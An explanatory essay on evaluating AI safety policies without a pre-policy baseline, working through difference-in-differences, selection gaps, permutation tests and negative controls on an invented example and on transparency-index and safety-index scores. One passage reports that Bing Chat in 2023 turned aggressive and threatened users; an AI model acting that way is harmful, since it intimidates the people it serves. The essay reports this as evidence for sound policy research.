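# Estimating the causal effects of AI safety policies without a pre-policy baseline

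## What a baseline does, and why AI safety policies often lack one

To evaluate a rule that applies to firms, an analyst would like to compare the firms' outcomes under the rule with the outcomes the same firms would have had without it. Nobody can observe the second set of outcomes, so analysts spend most of their effort finding a credible substitute. If a government assigns the rule by lottery, the firms that weren't selected can serve as the comparison. Otherwise, analysts use quasi-experimental designs, which build a comparison from differences in which firms came under the rule and when. Many of these designs depend on a baseline, which is outcome data from before the policy could affect the firms it covers.

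AI safety policies are rules meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Legislatures wrote some, and AI companies wrote others for themselves. Most are aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and at the few companies that train them. The first company policy dates from September 2023, and the first American state law of the kind took effect in January 2026. By then, hardly anyone had used the same method across several firms to measure the outcomes these rules were supposed to improve. An evaluation is still possible without those measurements, but it needs other assumptions and often answers a slightly different question.

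### Outcomes with and without a policy

For a given firm at a given date, statisticians write Y(1) for its outcome if the policy applies to it and Y(0) for its outcome if the policy does not. The effect of the policy on that firm is Y(1) − Y(0). The firm is either covered or not, so the data contain only one of the two numbers.

An invented example illustrates both. Suppose someone scores every AI firm's safety in three waves of measurement, with higher scores meaning safer. A policy covers Early firms from wave 1, Middle firms from wave 2, Late firms from wave 3, and Never firms not at all. It adds 10 points to a firm's score in the firm's first wave under the policy, 14 in its second and 18 in its third.

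| Group | Covered from | Score without the policy (waves 1, 2, 3) | Points the policy adds | Observed score (waves 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Wave 1 | 60, 66, 72 | 10, 14, 18 | 70, 80, 90 |
| Middle | Wave 2 | 50, 56, 62 | 0, 10, 14 | 50, 66, 76 |
| Late | Wave 3 | 40, 46, 52 | 0, 0, 10 | 40, 46, 62 |
| Never | Not covered | 50, 56, 62 | 0, 0, 0 | 50, 56, 62 |

A real analyst would have the dates of coverage and the observed scores, and nothing else.

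The quantity that most studies aim at is the effect on adopters, which the literature calls the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1]

Here D = 1 marks the adopters, D = 0 marks the comparison firms, and E[… | D = 1] is an average over the adopters alone. The ATT therefore does not measure the effect the policy would have on firms that never adopted it. The ATT also depends on when it is measured. If the groups are the same size, the effect on adopters in the example is 10 points in wave 1, when only Early firms are covered, 12 in wave 2 (the average of 14 and 10), and 14 in wave 3.

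The result also depends on how firms are weighted. If Early firms had three times as many users as Middle firms, and the analyst counted users instead of firms, the wave 2 figure would be 13. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, give an example from the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes. California makes up 4.5% of the states that expanded in 2014 but 27.7% of the adults aged 20 to 64 in those states, so it has much more influence on the average effect when the calculation counts adults instead of states. Frontier AI firms differ in size at least as much, and an evaluator has to decide whether a small laboratory counts as much as the maker of the most popular chatbot.

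### The difference-in-differences formula

Difference-in-differences takes the change over time in the adopters' outcome and subtracts the change over the same time in the comparison firms' outcome. In its simplest form there are two groups and two periods, with the policy starting between period 1 and period 2. The quantity wanted is the effect on adopters in period 2:

ATT = E[Y₂(1) | D = 1] − E[Y₂(0) | D = 1]

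We can compute the adopters' average score after the policy, E[Y₂(1) | D = 1], from their observed scores, but we have to infer what that average would have been without the policy, E[Y₂(0) | D = 1]. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) derive the second term from assumptions that can each be written in one line.

Parallel trends is the assumption that, without the policy, the average outcomes of adopters and comparison firms would have changed by the same amount:

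E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

Moving one term across gives the adopters' missing outcome as their own starting point plus the comparison firms' change:

E[Y₂(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₁(0) | D = 1] + E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

The starting point, E[Y₁(0) | D = 1], is what the adopters would have scored in period 1 with no policy on the way. The measured score equals it only if nobody had yet reacted to the policy. This is the assumption of no anticipation: Y₁(1) = Y₁(0) for every adopter. (It is enough, as Roth and colleagues point out in a footnote, for this to hold on average.) With both assumptions in place every term on the right is observable, and the effect on adopters becomes

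ATT = (E[Y₂ | D = 1] − E[Y₁ | D = 1]) − (E[Y₂ | D = 0] − E[Y₁ | D = 0])

In the example, Middle firms go from 50 to 66 between waves 1 and 2 while Never firms go from 50 to 56. The formula gives 16 − 6 = 10, which is the true effect.

The notation hides one more assumption. Writing a firm's outcome as Y(1) or Y(0) supposes that only its own status matters. With n firms and statuses d₁ to dₙ, no interference says that

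Yᵢ(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ) = Yᵢ(dᵢ)

so that firm i scores the same whatever its rivals are under.

Parallel trends is a weaker assumption than it may look. Roth and colleagues show that it holds if the outcome without the policy has the form α + φₜ + ε, where α is a fixed level for each firm, φₜ is a shift common to all firms at date t, and ε is a remainder that is unrelated, on average, to who adopts. In the invented example, α is 60 for Early firms, 50 for Middle and Never firms, and 40 for Late firms, and φₜ is 0, 6 and 12 in the three waves. Firms may therefore adopt first because they are already safer, but not because their scores were about to rise faster or slower than other firms' scores.

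Rearranging the formula once more brings out what the baseline is for:

ATT = (E[Y₂ | D = 1] − E[Y₂ | D = 0]) − (E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₁ | D = 0])

The left-hand bracket is the gap between adopters and comparison firms once the policy is running, which any later survey can measure. The right-hand bracket is the gap that existed before the policy, and measuring it requires a baseline. The example has no baseline for the Early firms. Their wave 1 score of 70 combines the 60 they would have scored without the policy and the 10 it added, and the two can't be separated using the observed scores.

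### Five ways a baseline goes missing

The simplest reason a baseline is missing is that nobody recorded the outcome. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) blame selective disclosure for part of this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on the incident, so analysts have little evidence of how such failures arose and how firms handled them before there were safety policies. Other outcomes are hard to measure even when firms cooperate fully. Testers can easily check whether a language model makes openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler associations survive the training that removes those statements and take much more effort to detect.

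The harms that matter most to legislators are too rare to be a practical measure of a policy's effect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The count of such events would be zero for nearly every firm in nearly every year, with or without the law. Evaluators therefore have to use a proxy, usually test scores, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. On such a benchmark, a firm whose models become more capable quickly will also appear to become safer quickly, whatever policy it is under.

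Sometimes measurement began only after companies had adopted safety policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organization that evaluates AI models, companies started publishing these policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025. When a scorecard starts in 2025, many of these companies are already treated, like the Early firms above. Later laws have the same problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine regulatory frameworks by a Washington think tank, found that the state bills that passed were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. Data from 2025 could therefore serve as a baseline only for what SB 53 added to the companies' existing policies. They can't be used to measure what the companies would be doing with neither their own safety policies nor the law, which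 is probably the more interesting question.

If firms anticipate a policy and respond early, a baseline measured before the policy starts already includes part of its effect. Suppose the Middle firms hear of the policy in advance and gain 4 points from it in wave 1, so they score 54 instead of 50. The formula then gives (66 − 54) − (56 − 50) = 6, which omits the 4 points they gained early. In general, if adopters have already gained *a* points by period 1, the formula gives ATT − *a*.

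AI firms seem to respond to laws before they take effect. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework, designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. Only California's law applied by then. The usual remedy, which Baker and colleagues advise, is to date the policy from its announcement if the announcement changed outcomes. That moves the baseline back to years for which there may be no data.

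A change in the measuring instrument is easier to overlook. If a new edition of a test lowers every firm's score by the same number of points, the subtraction removes the change, but other revisions do not cancel out. Suppose every score from wave 2 onward comes out a fifth lower. Late and Never firms now score 36.8 and 44.8 instead of 46 and 56, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. Difference-in-differences would then give an estimated policy effect of 2 points, even though neither group is under the policy yet.

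AI safety laws often change how incidents are counted. Since January 2026, frontier developers have had to notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This requirement alone will presumably increase the number of reports, so a rise after the law took effect could reflect more incidents or more reporting of the same incidents. Outside researchers will also struggle to distinguish these explanations for individual firms, because the office is to publish only anonymized annual summaries, beginning by January 1, 2027.

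Finally, the unit may not have existed before the policy. A model released in 2026 has no score for 2024. This will be normal under the state laws, which apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, because most of the models they will cover have not been built yet. A July 2026 Mondaq article put the number of models above that line at a handful, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

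An analyst can instead treat the company as the unit and score whatever model it currently sells. A company that predates the policy then has a pre-policy history, but its score will change when it replaces one model with another, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety policy. A company founded after the policy began has no pre-policy history at either the company or the model level.

### The policies and their dates

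By December 2026 the main policies were at different stages. Company policies are the oldest. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to write such policies, and METR counts four more signatories since then.

In the European Union, the AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and have been enforceable since August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses and in regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment,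 education and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into products that fall under EU safety legislation.

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Its act takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its annual independent audits, which neither of the other states requires, begin only on January 1, 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). No federal statute had displaced any of these laws. The attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State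 AI Laws* (2026). The leading bill in Congress was under revision, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would override only weaker state laws.

| Policy | Who is covered | Start, and status in December 2026 | Outcome data from before the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safety policies | Each company that publishes one; twelve by December 2025 | From September 2023; voluntary, and several since revised | Companies' own test results, published at their discretion; no known common series |
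| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first, 20 later | May 2024; voluntary | The earliest company policies, as documents; no known common series |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Company policies and model reports, as documents; no known common series |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Providers and users of AI in listed fields or in regulated products | Postponed to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 | None known; there is still time to collect some |
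| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | January 1, 2026; in force | Published company policies; no state record of incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same two thresholds | January 1, 2027; signed, registration open | One year of incident reports to California, public only as anonymized summaries |
| Illinois, annual audits | Developers above both thresholds | January 1, 2028; signed | No earlier audits under state law; filings in California and New York |

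The last column contains mostly documents. An evaluator studying disclosure can use them to establish whether a company had published a safety policy by a given month. The column has much less for an evaluator studying incidents or how models behave.

The three state laws also provide little staggered adoption, in which different firms come under a policy at different times and remain under it, even though the laws have different starting dates. Each law applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in practice means every major frontier developer, wherever it has its offices. The same companies came under California's law on one day and will come under New York's on another. Differences in timing between firms come mainly from the voluntary policies, or from a company growing past a threshold.

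The voluntary policies differ in content, so they are not a single treatment. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary), and eight state conditions for halting development. The policies also change over time. Google DeepMind's framework was in its third version by December 2025. An analyst who codes every company with a published policy as D = 1 is averaging over quite different commitments, and should probably say which of them the estimate is about.

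A baseline is still possible for policies that have not started. Researchers could score developers of high-risk systems in Europe during 2027, before their duties apply. But those duties were postponed a few days before they were due to apply in August 2026, so the score of any firm that had prepared for the original deadline would already include part of the policy's effect. Researchers could also measure the large frontier developers in 2027, before the Illinois audits begin. Those firms would already have been under California's law for a year or more and would be newly under New York's, so the measurements could support an estimate of what the audits add to those laws.

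## Comparing adopters and non-adopters after the policy

An evaluator without a baseline can still compare firms under a policy with firms outside it once the policy is running. In the invented example, Early firms lead Never firms by 20 points in wave 1, but the policy accounts for only 10 of those points.

The general result comes from taking the difference in average outcomes, then subtracting and adding the adopters' average outcome without the policy:

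E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = (E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The left bracket is the effect on adopters. The right bracket is the selection gap, the difference between the two groups that would have existed without the policy. For Early and Never firms in wave 1, the effect and the selection gap are each 10, so they sum to 20.

A selection gap can also hide an effect. In wave 3, the policy adds 10 points to the scores of Late firms, which would otherwise have been 10 points behind Never firms. Both groups therefore score 62, and comparing them suggests that the policy does nothing. This could also happen if a regulator imposed a rule on the firms with the worst records. In wave 2, comparing Middle and Never firms gives the correct effect of 10 points, because both groups would have scored 56 without the policy. An analyst who has only the observed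 scores can't tell which of these cases applies.

The comparison is more believable when firms did not choose which group they were in. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) describes two audits of facial recognition systems. In 2017, researchers found that three companies' systems were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, an audit of five systems found that the original three had narrowed these disparities considerably, while the two new systems had disparities about as large as the original three had in 2017. If the original three would have looked like the two new systems without a public audit, then the 2017 audit reduced their disparities. Comparing firms that did and did not sign a voluntary safety code is less believable, because better-resourced firms may be both more likely to sign and safer to begin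 with.

### Adjusting for observed characteristics

The standard remedy is to compare adopters with non-adopters that resemble them. Suppose that in wave 1, large firms would score 65 without the policy and small firms 45. Three quarters of Early firms are large, but only one quarter of Never firms are, which gives the example's averages of 60 and 50. With the policy's 10 points added, large Early firms score 75 and small ones 55. Comparing large firms with large firms recovers the true effect, 75 − 65 = 10, and so does comparing small firms with small firms, 55 − 45 = 10.

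With X standing for the characteristic, the adjusted estimate is

ATT = Σₓ P(X = x | D = 1) × (E[Y | D = 1, X = x] − E[Y | D = 0, X = x])

The analyst takes the difference within each type of firm and averages the differences according to how common each type is among adopters. This equals the effect on adopters if, for every type x,

E[Y(0) | D = 1, X = x] = E[Y(0) | D = 0, X = x]

The comparison assumes that adopters and non-adopters of the same type would have had the same average outcome without the policy. If Early firms also had stronger safety teams that raised their outcomes by 4 points at any firm size, and nobody had recorded this, the adjusted estimate would be 14.

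Adjustment also requires overlap, meaning that there are both adopters and non-adopters among firms with similar characteristics. If every large firm adopts, the analyst has no large non-adopters from which to estimate how large firms would have scored without the policy. The policy must also not have changed the characteristics being adjusted for. An analyst who compares firms with equally large safety teams will miss any effect the policy had by making firms hire more safety staff. This problem is hard to avoid without a baseline, because the analyst may only have data on firms' characteristics from after the policy began.

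### Signatories of the EU Code of Practice

AI companies' response to the EU's Code of Practice makes a good test case. Providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer have signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

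All eight are among the 13 companies that *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores on how much they disclose about their main model. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power ("upstream"), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release ("downstream"). Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public sources with help from an AI agent. Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could respond to their initial scores, and scores rose by 9.7 points on average during this stage.

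The signatories, including xAI, averaged 45.0 points, and the other five companies averaged 33.8. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the 11.2-point difference to downstream disclosures, such as information about usage policies, and believe the Code had not yet influenced the scores. The difference also changes substantially if a single company is removed or reclassified. Without IBM, whose 95 points are the highest score in the index's history, it shrinks to 4.1. If xAI counts as a non-signatory, which is defensible because it did not sign the transparency chapter, the difference grows to 18.9.

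The published scores are enough to try the adjustment described above. Wan and colleagues classify companies by whether they sell their models mainly to businesses, mainly to consumers, or to both. Among the companies that sell mainly to businesses, the three signatories average 68.7 and the one non-signatory, AI21 Labs, scored 66. Among those that sell to both, five signatories average 30.8 and two non-signatories average 29. Neither of the two companies that sell mainly to consumers signed, so the comparison excludes them. Weighted by the number of signatories in each group, the average difference is (3 × 2.7 + 5 × 1.8) / 8, or about 2.1 points.

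| Characteristic held fixed | Signatories' average lead, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2 |
| Business model | 2.1 |
| Who prepared the company's report | 5.7 |
| Headquarters in the United States or elsewhere | 20.1 |

Adjusting for business model nearly eliminates the lead, while adjusting for the location of headquarters nearly doubles it. Overlap fails when both are held fixed, because Mistral is then the only signatory with any non-signatories to compare it with (Alibaba and DeepSeek). The other seven signatories are all American companies that sell to businesses or to both markets, and every American company of those kinds in the index signed. A regression that included both characteristics would still produce an estimate, but for those seven companies it would extrapolate from non-signatories of other kinds.

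### The fall in the average from 58 to 40

The index has existed since 2023, but it changed so much between 2024 and 2025 that the drop in its average score can't be attributed to anything that happened to the companies in between. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the university's institute for AI research, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 unrounded).

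The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and derived the remaining 36 from old ones, sometimes setting a stricter standard. In 2024, for instance, a company could earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized.

The set of companies also changed. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 dropped out, and four new ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) came in with an average score of 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell only from 55.3 to 49.2, so most of the 17-point decline comes from the change in companies.

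The researchers also gathered information differently from year to year. According to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. In 2025, the reports companies prepared scored about twice as high as those the researchers prepared, partly because a company can disclose facts that outsiders can't find. The change in who supplied the information also affects the earlier rise from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The indicators were identical in those two years, but in 2023 the researchers searched for all the information themselves. Bommasani and colleagues found that when companies began submitting reports, each disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average.

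### A difference-in-differences from the published scores

Comparing signatories' changes with non-signatories' changes would remove any effect of these revisions that was the same for both groups. The May 2024 index came out more than a year before the Code, so it provides a rough baseline for the nine companies in both editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Signed the full Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
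| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Yes |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | No |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | No |

(AI21 Labs' 2024 score follows from its 25 points in 2023 and the 50-point increase that Bommasani and colleagues report.)

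The seven signatories lost 2.4 points on average and the two non-signatories lost 19. The difference-in-differences is therefore −2.4 − (−19) = 16.6 points in the signatories' favor. The result depends heavily on two companies:

| Companies included | Signatories' average change | Non-signatories' average change | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | −2.4 | −19.0 | 16.6 |
| Without Meta | −2.4 | −9.0 | 6.6 |
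| Without Mistral | +3.3 | −19.0 | 22.3 |
| Without Meta and Mistral | +3.3 | −9.0 | 12.3 |

Meta makes up half of the comparison group, so the estimate for all nine companies partly reflects problems specific to Meta, which published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral's score fell at least partly because the index assessed a model with publicly downloadable weights in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

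None of the four figures is a credible estimate of the effect of signing, because signing had little time to change what companies disclosed. The companies wrote their reports in May and June 2025. The European Commission published the Code on July 10 and, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), planned to list the signatories publicly on August 1. Companies could still have anticipated the Code while experts were drafting it, or changed their disclosures when they responded to their initial scores in August and September.

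Parallel trends is doubtful as well. Six of the nine companies also have scores from 2023. Between 2023 and 2024, the four that would later sign (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) gained 13 points on average, while AI21 Labs and Meta gained 28. The same calculation for that year therefore gives −15 points, before the Code existed. Groups that diverged by 15 points in one year are unlikely to be on parallel paths in the next.

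The changes to the index also affected the two groups unequally. All nine companies prepared their own reports in 2024. In 2025 the researchers had to prepare the first drafts for Anthropic and Mistral, both signatories, which probably lowered the signatories' scores. Leaving both companies out raises the estimate to 24 points. The revised indicators may also have favored companies with certain kinds of disclosure. Checking this would require re-scoring the 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators.

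### Inference with few firms

Even if signing had no effect, two groups of companies would rarely change by exactly the same amount. Analysts usually calculate a standard error to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, but the usual formulas rely on having many companies in each group, and one group here has only two.

A permutation test works with any number of firms. It starts from the hypothesis that signing changed no company's score, so each company's change from 2024 to 2025 would have been the same whether or not it signed. The analyst can then assign the seven signatures among the nine companies in every possible way and recalculate the difference-in-differences each time. The p-value is the proportion of assignments that give a difference-in-differences at least as large as the real one.

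There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to distribute k signatures among n companies, which is 36 for seven signatures and nine companies. In 8 of the 36, including the real one, the difference-in-differences is at least 16.6 points, so the p-value is 8/36, or 0.22. If equally large differences in the other direction also count as evidence of an effect, the number rises to 15 and the p-value to 0.42. Signatures distributed at random would quite often produce a gap as large as the one in the data.

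The p-value can never be smaller than one divided by the number of possible distributions of signatures, because the real distribution is always one of them. With nine companies and seven signatures, the minimum is 1/36, or 0.028. Without Meta, AI21 Labs is the only non-signatory, and any of the eight remaining companies could have been the one that didn't sign. The minimum is then 1/8, or 0.125, so the test could not reach the conventional 0.05 threshold however much signing raised scores. The full set of 13 companies with eight signatories allows 1,287 distributions, which is more than enough. Studies of the frontier AI industry will often have too few possible distributions, especially for policies that nearly every company adopts.

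A small p-value would not rule out selection either. The test assumes that signatures were assigned at random, but companies chose whether to sign. A reliable difference between the two groups could therefore reflect what kinds of company chose to sign rather than any effect of signing.

### Expert grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a later and broader set of scores. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies using evidence available up to June 3, 2026, ten months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The index has 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The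 institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66, and Mistral lowest, at 0.33. Five of the nine companies in the index signed the Code's safety and security chapter: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral. They average 1.59, and the other four average 0.89. All three Chinese companies in the index, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are non-signatories, so the gap of 0.70 combines any effect of the Code with other differences between Chinese and Western companies. Meta, the only Western non-signatory, scored 1.32, higher than two of the signatories.

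A more basic problem for anyone evaluating the Code is that signing it is one of the index's indicators, so a company that signed and changed nothing else could get a better grade. The experts also received notes on how the Code and three American state laws relate to each domain. An evaluator could drop the information-sharing domain, where the signature counts, and average the other five, but couldn't remove whatever influence the notes had on those grades. Outsiders can't calculate how much the experts disagreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

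Such grades are probably most useful for evaluating future policies. They cover practices that the transparency index mostly leaves out, such as whether a company's safety framework has clear thresholds and whether anyone can halt a release. The indicators have also been much more stable than the transparency index's. The 2026 edition kept 35 from the previous one, although one of the seven experts was new. The Code was already in place when the previous edition came out, so the two editions provide no baseline for it, but they could be part of a baseline for the Illinois audits that begin in 2028.

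### Negative-control outcomes

A negative-control outcome is one that the policy cannot affect but that the same differences between firms could. Writing N for such an outcome, N(1) = N(0) for every firm. The effect on adopters is then zero by construction, and the difference between the groups is all selection gap:

E[N | D = 1] − E[N | D = 0] = E[N(0) | D = 1] − E[N(0) | D = 0]

Suppose someone also rated how well the firms in the invented example handle billing complaints, on the same 100-point scale. A safety policy should not affect this. If Early firms led Never firms by 10 points, the analyst would suspect that Early firms were better run in general, and would stop treating their 20-point lead in safety as the policy's effect.

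Subtracting the 10-point lead on billing from the 20-point gap gives the true effect in this example, but subtraction is valid only if the selection gap is the same size for both outcomes. This assumption plays the same role as parallel trends in difference-in-differences. If Early firms led by only 4 points on billing, subtraction would give 16. A lead of zero would not rule out selection either, because Early firms could still have better safety teams and ordinary billing departments.

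The 2025 transparency scores are close to a negative control for the Code of Practice. If Wan and colleagues are right that the Code had not yet influenced those scores, the signatories' 11.2-point lead comes from selection and chance. If a later edition showed a 15-point lead among the same companies on the same indicators, an evaluator should attribute little of it to the Code. The control is imperfect because of late revisions to the scores and because companies may have acted in anticipation of the Code.

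Subtracting the 11.2 points from the later lead would be riskier than using them as a warning. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the future signatories were 15.6 points behind in 2024 and 0.9 points ahead in 2025. The selection gap in this industry can evidently move by more than 16 points in about a year with little or no influence from the policy, a change larger than most effects an evaluator would hope to find.

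## Difference-in-differences when no firm changes status, or when a policy is withdrawn

Some evaluators will have two waves of measurement but no firm that came under the policy between them. One group of firms was under the policy at both waves, and the other at neither. The evaluator can still subtract one group's change from the other's. In *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings*, Shahn and Hatfield (2025) worked out how to interpret the result in this case and seven others, including several in which a policy ends.

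### Two groups that never change status

A firm's outcome may depend on its earlier status as well as its current one, so the notation has to track both. Write Y₁(a₁) for the outcome in period 1 and Y₂(a₁, a₂) for the outcome in period 2, where each a is 1 if the policy applies in that period and 0 if it doesn't. D = 1 marks the firms under the policy in both periods, and D = 0 marks the firms outside it in both. The difference-in-differences formula then uses the first group's outcomes with the policy and the second group's outcomes without it:

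DiD = E[Y₂(1,1) − Y₁(1) | D = 1] − E[Y₂(0,0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

Parallel trends allows the last term to refer to the first group instead:

DiD = E[Y₂(1,1) − Y₁(1) | D = 1] − E[Y₂(0,0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1]

All four outcomes now belong to the same firms, and grouping them by period gives

DiD = E[Y₂(1,1) − Y₂(0,0) | D = 1] − E[Y₁(1) − Y₁(0) | D = 1]

This is the policy's effect in period 2 minus its effect in period 1. In the invented example, Early firms go from 70 to 80 between waves 1 and 2, while Never firms go from 50 to 56. The formula gives 10 − 6 = 4. The policy added 10 points in wave 1 and 14 in wave 2, so 4 is the correct change in the effect but a poor estimate of the effect in either wave.

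If the policy had added 10 points in both waves, Early firms would have scored 76 in wave 2 and the formula would have given zero. It would also give zero for a policy that had no effect in either wave. A negative result would mean that the effect had shrunk, though the policy could still be doing a lot of good.

The change in the effect can be worth knowing in itself. Shahn and Hatfield suggest using it to learn whether a program's impact is fading, and the result holds even if unrecorded differences between firms determined which ones joined. An evaluator who used scores from 2025 and 2026 to compare AI companies that adopted safety policies in 2023 with companies that never did would be estimating this change. If the effect had grown, the cause could be longer experience with the policies, more capable models with more risks for the policies to address, or revisions to the policies themselves.

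The answer also depends on the scale. If the policy always raised a firm's score by 20%, early firms would score 72 and 79.2 instead of 60 and 66. The formula would then give 7.2 − 6 = 1.2 points, even though the percentage effect is constant.

### Why nobody can check the trends

Analysts usually support parallel trends by showing that the two groups moved together in several periods before the policy. Here that would require scores for Early firms from before they adopted, and there are none. (If such scores turned up, as Shahn and Hatfield point out, an ordinary difference-in-differences around the adoption date might be the better study.)

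Collecting more waves after adoption doesn't solve the problem. Early firms score 70, 80 and 90 in the three waves because, in the example, their scores without the policy would have risen by 6 points a wave and the policy's effect grew by 4 points a wave. But they would have the same scores if the effect had stayed at 10 points and their scores without the policy would have risen by 10 points a wave. The formula gives 4 in both cases, and in the second case all of it comes from a failure of parallel trends.

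Another difficulty is that earlier exposure may have changed the trend the firms would now follow without the policy. Suppose the policy had started years before wave 1. The missing outcome could then be either what Early firms would have scored if they had never been under the policy, or what they would have scored if it had ended just before wave 1. Say the first is 60 and then 66, as before. The second might be 66 and then 68, because firms that had just left the policy would still have some of its benefits but would gradually lose them.

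| Outcome without the policy | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Effect in wave 1 | Effect in wave 2 | Change in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy never applied | 60 | 66 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Policy ended just before wave 1 | 66 | 68 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The formula gives 4 for both comparisons. This is correct for the first but not the second, because firms losing the policy's benefits would have improved by only 2 points while Never firms improved by 6. Shahn and Hatfield note that "untreated" can mean never exposed, unaffected by the exposure, or no longer affected by it. An evaluator has to choose one of these meanings before deciding whether parallel trends is plausible.

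### Two readings of a study of universal health coverage

Shahn and Hatfield illustrate the ambiguity with a study of childhood immunization by Kim, Headley and Tozan (2024), *The synergistic impact of Universal Health Coverage and Global Health Security*. The data cover 192 countries before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A difference-in-differences between countries with high and low scores for universal health coverage gave an estimate of 1.14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.90.

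If we treat health coverage as the policy, the high-scoring countries had it in both periods and the others had it in neither, so the figure is a change in the policy's effect. On this reading, health coverage raised immunization by 1.14 points more during the pandemic than before it. If we instead treat the pandemic as the exposure, it reached both groups between the two periods and reduced immunization by 1.14 points less in countries with high coverage.

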